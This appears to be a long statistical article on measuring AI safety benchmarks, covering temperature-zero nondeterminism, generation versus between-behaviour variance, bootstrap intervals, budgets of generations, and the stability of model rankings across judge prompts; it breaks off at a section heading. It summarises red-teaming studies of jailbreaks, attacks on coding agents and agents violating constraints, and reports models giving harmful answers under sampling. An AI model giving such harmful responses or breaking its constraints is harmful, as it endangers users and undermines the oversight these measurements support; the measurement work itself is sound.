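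### Why temperature zero still leaves some randomness

Hosted models often give different outputs for the same prompt even under greedy decoding, as the small open models did in Larsen's tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Other users' requests can therefore change the token scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can reverse their order, and the response then continues from a different token.

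Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Software that always adds numbers in the same order made all 1,000 responses identical, but it took 42 seconds in a speed test instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34%.

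This randomness can change answers as well as wording. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. The best and worst runs differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without any speed optimisations, the results did not vary between runs.

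Answers usually varied less across runs than the text around them. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of a set of navigation puzzles, but the same text for only 46%. Harmfulness labels probably vary less than the wording of responses, since a judge can give two different refusals the same label.

The amount of variation differs widely between models. *The Great Pretender* (2026) queried two Claude models ten times per prompt at temperature zero and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) estimated the temperature at which a stable local model's responses vary as much as a hosted model's do at a nominal zero. Their estimates were 0.075 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, based on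 answers of at most 32 tokens.

At a temperature of 0.075, a model would almost always choose a refusal token that scores 2 points above a compliant one. If the gap were only 0.1 points, it would choose the compliant token about 21% of the time. The remaining randomness therefore mainly affects near ties, so it doesn't reproduce the variation that users see at normal temperatures or remove the bias of a greedy run. Where it affects each response independently, it is part of the generation variance, which the behaviour bootstrap already includes.

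### When the claim covers only the listed behaviours

For a fixed list, the correct standard error depends on W, which can't be estimated from one label per behaviour. The 70 harmful labels could come from Model D, whose label for each behaviour never changes between runs, so W is zero and a rerun would give exactly the same rate. They could also come from a model with a 17.5% chance of a harmful response on every behaviour, whose standard error for the fixed list would be the full 1.90 points. Model A's standard error of 0.97 points lies between these extremes.

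The behaviour bootstrap is safe here because W can't exceed the total variance, but its interval is usually too wide by an unknown amount. A second generation per behaviour solves this. Two independent labels for a behaviour disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of behaviours with conflicting labels estimates W. Model A would give conflicting labels on about 30 of its 400 behaviours, or 7.5%, which gives the correct W of 0.0375. Repeating only 100 randomly chosen behaviours would take fewer generations, and the standard error would typically be off by about 18%.

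### Effects shared by a whole run

The behaviour bootstrap gives too narrow an interval when something shifts all the responses in a run in the same direction, such as a provider adding a safety filter or changing a hidden system prompt. This doesn't matter if the claim is only about the model on the day of the test. But for a claim about the following months, testing more behaviours can't reduce the error from the shift, just as it can't reduce the error from the choice of judge. Extra generations in the same run wouldn't help either, because they would share the shift.

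An evaluator can accidentally create a shared effect by giving every request the same random seed. If the software then used the same random numbers for every response, Model A's 60 wavering behaviours might all turn out the same way. In that case, the measured rate would be either 10%, with an interval of 7.1% to 12.9%, or 25%, with an interval of 20.8% to 29.2%. Neither interval contains the true rate of 17.5%.

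However, a cause shared across behaviours doesn't always move their results in the same direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change responses significantly. If a new GPU turns some refusals into harmful answers and about as many harmful answers into refusals, most of the effect averages out across behaviours.

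An evaluator can check for a shared effect by repeating the whole benchmark on different days or servers and comparing the overall rates. Generation noise alone would give Model A's rates a standard deviation of 0.97 points, so a much larger spread would point to something that affects whole runs. Wang's objection to measuring noise from overall scores doesn't apply to this check, because the more precise question-by-question method assumes that responses to different questions vary independently. Wang notes that this is true of sampling seeds but not of training seeds.

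This comparison needs a baseline because the best and worst runs would differ even without a shared effect. In tests by Atil and colleagues, Llama 3 70B answered 63 of 100 college maths problems correctly in some of its ten runs and incorrectly in others. If those answers varied independently, the best and worst runs would typically be 9 to 12 points apart. A 15-point range on a task of this size is therefore weak evidence of a shared effect.

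### Claims about individual behaviours

One response gives very little information about a single behaviour, since a model that responds harmfully 90% of the time still gives a harmless response one time in ten. In a typical run of Model A, 30 of the 330 behaviours labelled harmless are wavering ones that draw harmful responses half the time. A developer who used the run as a list of problems to fix would work on the 70 behaviours labelled harmful and miss these 30.

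Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how often sampling changes a refusal in seven open models. At temperature 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. But when each prompt was sampled ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model. Non-refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary use, because most chatbots run at lower temperatures. Some of the prompts were also harmless, so answering them would not count as a harmful response.

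An average can hide changes in the success probabilities of individual prompts. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, these probabilities became much more spread out as the temperature rose, even though their average barely moved. Finding the prompts with intermediate probabilities requires repeated generations for each prompt.

### Matching the data to the claim

The table shows how the behaviour bootstrap performs for common combinations of data and claim. The results for claims about new behaviours assume that the benchmark's behaviours are an independent sample of the behaviours the claim covers.

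| Data collected | Claim | Behaviour bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled response per behaviour | Average harmful rate on new behaviours, at the same settings | Right |
| Several sampled responses per behaviour, kept together | Average harmful rate on new behaviours, at the same settings | Right, and narrower than with one response |
| One sampled response per behaviour | Long-run rate on the listed behaviours | Usually too wide, by an amount the data can't show |
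| Several sampled responses per behaviour | Long-run rate on the listed behaviours | Usually too wide; the labels can supply the correct width |
| One response per behaviour at temperature zero | Average rate on new behaviours with greedy decoding | Right, if any remaining randomness is independent |
| One response per behaviour at temperature zero | Average rate on new behaviours with sampled responses | Aimed at another quantity |
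| One run with a shift common to all responses | Average rate across runs, servers or model versions | Too narrow |
| One sampled response per behaviour | Chance of harm for a particular behaviour | Aimed at another quantity |

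## How much harmful responses vary between generations

Model A's 60 wavering behaviours are invented. The gain from running each request more than once depends on how many real requests waver like them. Several studies have run the same harmful prompts many times, but most report how often the labels change, so their results must first be converted into a generation variance.

### Flip rates and the advice to draw three responses

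Larsen took 491 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 385 from HarmBench. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial answer or compliance. A prompt flips if the responses from its five seeds at one temperature don't all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Gemma 3 12B had the lowest flip rate (12.6%) and Llama 3.1 8B the highest (23.6%).

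A flip rate is hard to interpret because it rises with the number of responses drawn per prompt. If each response has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, the prompt flips in 23% of sets of five responses and 64% of sets of twenty. The flip rate also includes changes from refusal to partial answer, which a benchmark with yes/no labels may ignore. Over all 20 responses per prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers were counted as harmful, and 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

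The share of labels that disagree with their prompt's majority is easier to convert to W. With partial answers counted as harmful, this share averaged 3.2%. A prompt with a minority share of m has a variance of m(1 − m), which lies between m/2 and m, so W is roughly between 0.017 and 0.034 after a small correction for having only 20 draws. The average harmful rate under the same scoring was 17.1%, almost the same as Model A's. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.76 to 0.88, compared with 0.74 for Model A, so Model A is slightly noisier than these four real models.

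Responses vary much more for some kinds of request than for others. Larsen grouped prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A benchmark's generation variance may therefore depend heavily on whether it includes borderline categories such as copyright.

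Larsen also measured how often the label of a single response differs from the majority label of the 20 responses to the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all temperatures pooled, this happened on about 7.5% of prompts. The majority label of three responses differed on 4.9%. Larsen therefore advises drawing at least three responses per prompt. A revision from October 2026 recommends one response for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

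Estimating an average harmful rate requires only one response per behaviour. Drawing three, for 1,200 responses in total, would cut Model A's standard error from 1.90 points to 1.73, while drawing one response for each of 1,200 different behaviours would cut it to 1.10. When *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents, ran the same 60 cases three times, the overall success rate stayed fairly stable. The count changed by at most one case in 27 of 30 risk categories, but the categories averaged only two cases each, so one case is half of an average category.

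The majority of three responses labels a prompt more reliably than a single response if the prompt leans clearly one way. If a prompt draws harmful responses 20% of the time, a single response labels it harmful 20% of the time, but a majority of three does so only 10% of the time. If the chance is 50%, neither label is correct. Larsen's agreement figures partly hide this, because the responses being tested also count towards the majority. When a prompt is evenly balanced, one of five responses matches the majority of the five 69% of the time, but a new response would match it only 50% of the time.

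Three responses are too few to find rare failures reliably. A failure with a 5% chance of occurring in each response appears in only 14% of sets of three, and it takes 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model gave 100 answers to each of 50 requests at temperature 0.8, and about 42% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. The harmful rate across all 5,000 answers could therefore be anywhere from about 0.42%, if each of those requests produced one harmful answer, to 42%, if they produced one every time.

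### Studies with more responses per prompt

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, borrows stress testing from electronics. In a calibration phase, Gemma 3N answered each prompt 100 times per temperature and failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The main phase tested four models on about 225 prompts, first with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, then with 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

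The three-response run allows another rough estimate of the generation variance. On average 14.4% of responses failed, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. These figures imply that between 6% and 12% of combinations had mixed results, so W is between 0.02 and 0.04 and the intraclass correlation is between about 0.65 and 0.83, not far from the estimate for Larsen's models. But not all of these failures are harmful. In a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater counts as a failure any response that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent, including gibberish.

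Sampling more responses per prompt does not raise the expected average failure rate, because a prompt's first response is as likely to fail as its hundredth. It does raise the share of prompts that have failed at least once. Broadwater reports that failure estimates rise with the number of responses and level off after about 20 to 50, and concludes that small samples underestimate the risk, which is misleading for an average failure rate. More responses also make the estimate for each prompt more precise, though slowly. For a prompt that fails 5% of the time, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points after 20 responses and 2.2 after 100.

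In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. They tested each version on 200 harmful prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and computed intervals with a paired behaviour bootstrap. Their own training method lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the interval for the change was −7.6 to −3.5 percentage points.

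The study sampled eight responses per prompt after two greedy runs of the same models disagreed. A version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, was 3.0 points less safe than the original in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other. The judge wasn't the main cause, since its verdicts were unanimous on 98.67% of the second run's saved outputs when it graded them five times. Generation noise may not fully explain the disagreement either. The two differences were 8.5 points apart, but even if all the variance came from the generations, the gap would typically be 3.9 points, so the runs were either unlucky or subject to some shared effect. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.6.

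The designs differ enough that their rates are not directly comparable:

| Study | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Temperature | Judge | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 876 | 5 at each temperature | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku; Llama 3.1 70B for some results | Any change between refusal, partial answer and compliance |
| Broadwater, main phase | About 225 | 100, 50, 20 | 0, 0.5, 0.8 | Not named | Any response that isn't safe and coherent |
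| Latif and colleagues, final test | 200 | 8 | 0.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Harmful help anywhere in the response, including visible reasoning |

The choice of judge affects both the measured rate of harmful responses and how much they appear to vary between generations. On a shared set of responses, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that fall comes from removing judge noise, but dropping disputed responses also removes real variation, because judges disagree on borderline responses.

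Generation noise may also change as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran attacks on coding agents four times for each combination of task and agent software. On combinations where both an older and a newer Qwen model failed at least once, the older one failed in 96.1% of runs and the newer one in 76.2%. The rate fell similarly between two versions of Claude Opus, from 95.0% to 76.6%, but much less between two GPT models, from 93.6% to 89.0%. The newer models failed less consistently where they were still vulnerable. But the newer Qwen model had no failures on 310 combinations where the older one had failed, and consistent safety adds no generation noise, so W could increase or decrease overall.

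### Generation noise when comparing two models

Generation noise matters more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between behaviours cancels. Wang measured generation noise and the variation between questions for many pairs of models on capability benchmarks. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, generation noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to generation noise was typically more than twice the one due to the questions, so the variance was more than 4 times as large. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the standard error was about 6 times as large and the variance about 36 times. At lower temperatures, the variation between questions can be larger, as it was on CRUXEval.

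These ratios may not apply to harmful responses. Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, and Wang notes that how well the findings generalise "remains to be tested". Wang's theoretical model, which fits those data well, implies an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for a single language model. The estimates from Larsen's and Broadwater's data are higher, so harmfulness labels seem more consistent across generations.

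When k is small, much of the variance of p̂_A − p̂_B across behaviours can be generation noise. Wang's small-k correction subtracts it, as Zhou and colleagues do for a single model's rate:

between-behaviour variance = variance of (p̂_A − p̂_B) − average of [p̂_A(1 − p̂_A) + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)] / (k − 1)

Dividing by k − 1 instead of k corrects the same shortfall as in the within-behaviour bootstrap. With five generations each, the p̂ differences between Models A and B have a variance of about 0.0160. The average in the second term is 0.0588, and dividing it by k − 1 = 4 gives 0.0147. Subtracting this from the variance leaves the true value of 0.0013. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be about 12 times too large, however many behaviours the benchmark had. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that uncorrected estimates were off by 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

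The corrected estimate is right on average but can be imprecise. For Models A and B, it would typically be off by about 0.003, more than twice the true value, and would often be negative. One model in Indeed's tests on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, had a negative estimate. A negative estimate is best read as a sign that the between-behaviour variance is too small to measure with the available data.

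Indeed's comparisons of step-by-step and direct answers, made at temperature 0, also show that the balance between variation across questions and variation across runs can differ widely. For Gemma 3 12B on maths, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 42 points and helped on largely the same questions in every run. The intraclass correlation of the difference was 0.89, and five runs narrowed the interval by only 3% compared with one. For Qwen 3 8B on maths, accuracy differed by only 1 point and the correlation was 0.02, so five runs narrowed the interval by 54%. Repeated runs therefore help most when two systems are nearly equal, which is also when evaluators most need precision.

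Comparable figures for harmful responses are hard to find, though some paired intervals exist. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and found that misconduct rose by 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, with both intervals excluding zero. But the width of a paired interval can't separate variance between generations from variance between prompts. Latif and colleagues' interval for GRPO, for example, fits a generation variance of 0.128 with no variation between prompts as well as it fits a between-prompt variance of 0.016 with no generation noise.

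The closest evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests, then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at temperature 1. For every pair of models, they correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 for models built from the same pretrained model, 0.811 when the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, and 0.779 when the training data differed as well.

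A correlation like this can be turned into a ratio of variances. Suppose two models have the same B and W, and their probabilities have correlation r across behaviours. The difference then has a between-behaviour variance of 2B(1 − r) and a generation variance of 2W, so

generation variance / between-behaviour variance = W / (B × (1 − r))

The range for Larsen's models implies a W/B between about 0.14 and 0.32. At a correlation of 0.984, generation noise in the difference would be roughly 9 to 20 times the between-behaviour variance, and at 0.811 it would be 0.7 to 1.7 times. Wang's finding therefore probably holds for harmful responses when the two models are versions of one another, but for separately pretrained models either source could be larger. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different models and prompts, and because Chang and colleagues measured non-refusal,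 not harm.

### A budget for behaviours and generations

These variances can be used to decide how many generations to draw. Let c_b be the cost of adding one behaviour, including writing and checking it, and c_g the cost of generating and judging one response. A benchmark with n behaviours and k generations each costs n × (c_b + k × c_g). If the budget is C, it pays for n = C/(c_b + k × c_g) behaviours, and the variance of the harmful rate becomes

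(B + W/k) × (c_b + k × c_g) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on k. One is B × c_g × k, which grows because extra generations leave less money for behaviours. The other is W × c_b / k, which shrinks because they average out noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best k = √( (W × c_b) / (B × c_g) )

For a comparison of two models, B and W are the variances of the difference between them. Comparing Model A with Model B gives B = 0.0013 and W = 0.0735. If adding a behaviour takes the same resources as adding a generation, the best k is about 7.6, or 8 generations per behaviour in practice. For Model A's rate alone, the formula gives 0.6, so one generation per behaviour is best.

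The next table shows what a budget of 3,600 units would buy if each behaviour and each generation cost one unit.

| Generations per behaviour | Behaviours | Standard error, A minus B (points) | Standard error, Model A's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 171 | 0.54 | 2.52 |

For the comparison, any number of generations from 3 to 20 gives a result within about 5% of the best. This wide range helps because the between-behaviour variance of a difference is so hard to estimate. The estimate of the rate itself becomes much less precise as the number of generations grows, so an evaluator who wants to publish both would do better with three generations than with eight. One recommendation is to start with three to five runs per input and use them to estimate the intraclass correlation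 before adding more.

Models A and B are unusually similar, with a correlation of 0.995 between their probabilities. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 for models with the same pretraining. With Model A's variances and equal costs, the best k would be about 5 at that correlation and 1 at a correlation of 0.811.

But the two costs are rarely equal. If writing and checking a behaviour costs 100 times as much as a generation, the best k is ten times as large as it is with equal costs, which gives 6 for Model A's rate and 14 for a comparison at a correlation of 0.811. If an agent works for an hour on each attempt, a generation may cost more than the behaviour. In that case, one attempt at each of many tasks is often best. If no behaviours can be added to the list, the formula doesn't apply, and more generations are the only way to gain precision.

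*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) is an extreme case, with about 240 responses per model to each of only ten prompts. Having this many responses suits its tests of individual prompts, including one where the harmful-response rate was 4.1% for one model and 70.7% for another. To compare models across all the prompts, the paper treats the data as ten paired differences, one per prompt. If the variance between prompts equaled the variance between responses to the same prompt, 240 responses per prompt would be the best use of a budget for this comparison only if a new prompt cost 57,600 times as much as a response.

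## What single generations do to rankings and other stability measures

Safety studies often rank several models and then measure how much the ranking depends on choices such as the wording of the judge's instructions. One response per behaviour is enough to estimate some measures of stability, but it biases others, and some can't be estimated without repeated generations. Xinran Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* is a useful example because it reports several stability measures from single responses.

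### Twelve judge prompts and one set of responses

Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 textual behaviours, at temperature zero. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every response under 12 judge prompts. The prompts share one definition of harm but differ in whether they ask the judge to assess each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they give it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations has three wordings.

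The swing is the gap between a model's highest and lowest harmful rate across the 12 prompts. DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing, 24.2 points (from 13.3% to 37.5%). Resampling the behaviours 1,000 times gave an interval of 20.4 to 28.7 points for that swing. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, 2.1 points. Copyright requests, a quarter of the list, had a swing of 39.6 points, while no other category exceeded 5.4.

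The ranking of the models changed much less. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of models in two rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives a tau of 13/15, or 0.87. Zhang's average tau over all pairs of prompts was 0.89, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.96. On average, then, the rankings from two prompts differed in the order of less than one pair of models.

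The swings were large but the ranking was stable because some prompts gave higher harmful rates for nearly every model. The third wording in each combination gave an average harmful rate of 17.0% across the six models, compared with 9.7% for the other wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of ratings, distinguishes errors that change the order of the rated items from errors that move all the scores together. Both kinds matter to a regulator with a 20% limit, but only the first matters to a company choosing the safer of two models.

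### How the reversal rate counts

Zhang also reports a reversal rate for each pair of models, which is the share of the 1,000 resamples in which the pair's order differs between at least two of the 12 prompts. The last column below counts the orders in the published rates, before any resampling.

| More harmful model on average, then the other | Reversal rate | Prompts where the first is higher / lower / tied |
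|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 11 / 1 / 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 11 / 0 / 1 |
| GPT-4.1, MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | 11 / 0 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2 | 16.5% | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 1.0% or less | 12 / 0 / 0 |

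Only two of the 15 pairs change order between prompts. MiniMax is not more harmful than GPT-4.1 under any prompt, yet their reversal rate is 51.5%. Both models score 4.2% under one prompt, so resampling the behaviours often makes MiniMax slightly more harmful there, while GPT-4.1 remains more harmful under most of the others. A near-tie under one of the 12 prompts is enough for the whole resample to count as a reversal. Zhang's text describes MiniMax's position as the safest model as stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples, which doesn't match the 51.5% and 16.5% in the table.

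The reversal rate also depends on how many prompts the study includes. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of reversing a pair's order in a resample, two prompts would give different orders in 9.5% of resamples, and at least two of 12 prompts would do so in 46%. Real prompts label the same responses, so their errors overlap and the rate rises more slowly. But adding a prompt can't lower the rate, so reversal rates from studies with different numbers of prompts aren't comparable.

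Zhang's rule is suited to testing whether an order holds for every prompt in a given set. *SafetyRepro* ran a similar test on settings such as prompt templates and scoring rules, and found that changing them could flip comparisons between models on benchmarks including TruthfulQA and XSTest. But Zhang's rule greatly overstates how often two evaluators with different prompts would disagree. If each picked a different one of Zhang's 12 prompts at random, the published rates imply that they would rank GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet in opposite orders 27% of the time, not 83.6%.

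### The chance that a repeat reverses the order

Even with a single judge prompt, the question "how often would the order reverse?" can mean three things. Suppose Models A and B each give one response per behaviour, and Model A's observed rate is 1.5 points higher.

Ranking instability can mean the share of bootstrap resamples that reverse the order. The resampled gaps centre on 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.37, so zero is 1.10 standard errors below the centre. About 14% of resamples reverse the order, counting half of the exact ties as reversals.

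The other two meanings concern a real repeat of the test, either on 400 new behaviours or on the same behaviours with new generations. Both chances are about 22%, which is higher than the bootstrap share because the original result and the repeat each contain an error. Let δ be the true gap, and let e₁ and e₂ be independent errors with variance V:

first gap = δ + e₁

repeat gap = δ + e₂

repeat gap − first gap = e₂ − e₁, which has variance V + V = 2V

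The standard error for predicting the repeat is therefore √2 × 1.37 = 1.93 points. Zero is 0.78 of these standard errors below 1.5, so a normal distribution centred at 1.5 has 22% of its area below zero. For the same behaviours, V includes only generation noise, and its square root is 1.36 points, which also gives 22%.

This calculation needs an assumption about the true gap, δ, because the analyst has already seen the first gap. A flat prior treats every value of δ as equally plausible before the test. After the test, δ has a normal distribution centred on 1.5 with variance V, and the repeat's error adds another V. If the analyst knew that δ was 1.5 points, only the repeat's error would matter, and the chance would be 14% again.

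The flat prior is probably too optimistic. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, compared it with the results of about 46,000 medical studies, where large effects were rare. For an observed effect 1.04 standard errors from zero, the flat prior gives a 23% chance that a repeat has the opposite sign, while the medical data give 32%. Language models may have a different spread of true gaps, but developers often compare closely related models, where small gaps are likely. Models A and C are an extreme case because their rates are equal in the wider pool, so half of all repeats on new behaviours would reverse their order, whatever gap the first test showed.

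The calculation also assumes that any new behaviours come from the same pool. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, add 2τ² to the variance when the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of τ. If the gap between Models A and B varied with a standard deviation of 1 point between pools of behaviours written by different teams, the chance of a reversal would rise from 22% to 27%.

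New behaviours make little difference for Models A and B but can matter for other pairs. The next table shows the same flat-prior calculation for other pairs with an observed gap of 1.5 points.

| Models compared | Resamples that reverse | Repeat reverses, new behaviours | Repeat reverses, same behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14% | 22% | 22% |
| A and C | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| Two models whose labels never change, with the same 18 to 12 split of disagreements | 14% | 22% | 0% |

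Like Models A and D, the first and last pairs can produce exactly the same labels, and only repeated generations can distinguish them. Repeated generations also make the order more reliable. With five generations per behaviour and the same observed gap, the figures for Models A and B fall to about 1%, 5% and 4%.

When two models are truly tied, the bootstrap share is equally likely to land anywhere between 0% and 50%, and a larger benchmark doesn't bring it closer to 50%. In one comparison out of ten, it is below 5% by chance.

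Ties cause further problems when the bootstrap is used to rank several models. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks because they tend to be too short when the institutions are similar. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) discusses using resamples smaller than the original sample, which solves the problem but requires the analyst to choose their size.

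*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) takes a safer approach, computing intervals for all the pairwise differences that are wide enough to hold simultaneously, then deriving the possible ranks from them. If one of six models is clearly more harmful than two others and clearly less harmful than one, its rank is between third and fifth, counting from the least harmful.

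### Which way single responses bias other measures

Generating new responses would change Zhang's swings less than those in many other studies, because all 12 judge prompts label the same responses. If a borderline request happens to get a refusal, the harmful rate is lower under every prompt that would have labeled an answer harmful, so much of the effect cancels out in the swing.

The noise doesn't cancel when each condition needs its own responses, as in a comparison of 12 system prompts for the tested model. According to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, the highest and lowest of 12 draws from a normal distribution are 3.26 standard deviations apart on average. If Model A generated new responses to the same 400 behaviours in each of 12 identical conditions, the expected swing would be 3.2 points. If each condition also used new behaviours, the expected swing would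 be 6.2 points, so a swing of that size would be no evidence that the conditions matter.

The expected range also grows with the number of conditions, which complicates Zhang's comparison of swings. The average swing across all 12 prompts was 13.4 points. The largest swing among three wordings of the same type averaged 10.8 points, or 81% as much, and Zhang concludes that wording matters more than the type of prompt. If type made no difference and the 12 rates were normal draws, this share would be about 82%. The gap between 10.8 and 13.4 points is therefore close to what we would expect if type had no effect, which supports Zhang's conclusion.

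Noise in the judge's labels could also produce the intervals that exclude zero, which Zhang treats as evidence that the prompts really disagree. This is because a swing can't be negative and is zero only if all 12 rates are equal. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judge models ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. On one benchmark, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in Zhang's study, was also among the noisier judges. These judges were choosing the better of two answers, so their noise on harmfulness labels could differ.

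If the judge were equally likely to label 8 of GPT-4.1's 400 responses harmful or harmless, 12 runs of one judge prompt would have an expected swing of 1.2 points, more than half of the model's published 2.1-point swing. Judge noise can't explain DeepSeek's 24.2-point swing. If every DeepSeek label that changed between the most lenient and strictest judge prompts went from harmless to harmful, the paired formula would give an interval of 20.0 to 28.4 points, close to the published interval.

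Labels can be unstable even when the swing is small, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found this in a test of tool use. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 2 points across four wordings of the instructions, but the wording changed which tasks the model passed.

Zhang's tau compares rankings based on the same responses, so it is too optimistic for readers who want to know how well two separate teams' rankings would agree. A second team with its own judge prompt would normally generate its own responses too, and the extra noise would usually lower the agreement. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) measured the noise from single responses on four maths contests. They ranked 20 models using one response to each of the 120 problems and compared this with the ranking from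 80 responses per problem. The average tau was 0.865, so about 13 of the 190 pairs of models were ordered differently, ignoring ties. The drop in agreement would probably be smaller on HarmBench, which has more items and steadier labels.

Greedy responses can make a ranking more repeatable but less accurate. When Hariri and colleagues combined each sampled response with a greedy one, the ranking varied less between draws, but its tau with the 80-response ranking fell to 0.786 because greedy decoding favoured some models over others.

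This is a reason to take seriously Zhang's warning that new responses could change the stability estimates, at least for models that people use with sampling. Some of the responses may also not have been greedy. *The One-Word Census* (2026) requested temperature zero from 105 model services and found that 47 ignored the setting, including every Claude model, although Zhang may have used a different service.

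Because single sampled labels include generation noise, they also exaggerate the differences between behaviours. For Model A, their variance is 35% larger than the true between-behaviour variance. For the same reason, they make models look less alike than they are:

correlation of single labels = true correlation × √(intraclass correlation of A × intraclass correlation of B)

The true correlation between models A and B is 0.995, but their intraclass correlations are 0.74 and 0.73, so the correlation between their single labels is only 0.73. With five generations per behaviour, it would be 0.93. A researcher with single labels might conclude that the two models have partly different weaknesses, when they have the same 60 wavering behaviours. Wang warns that noisy answers also undermine methods that estimate each question's difficulty or filter out supposedly bad questions.

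### An experiment that would test the rankings

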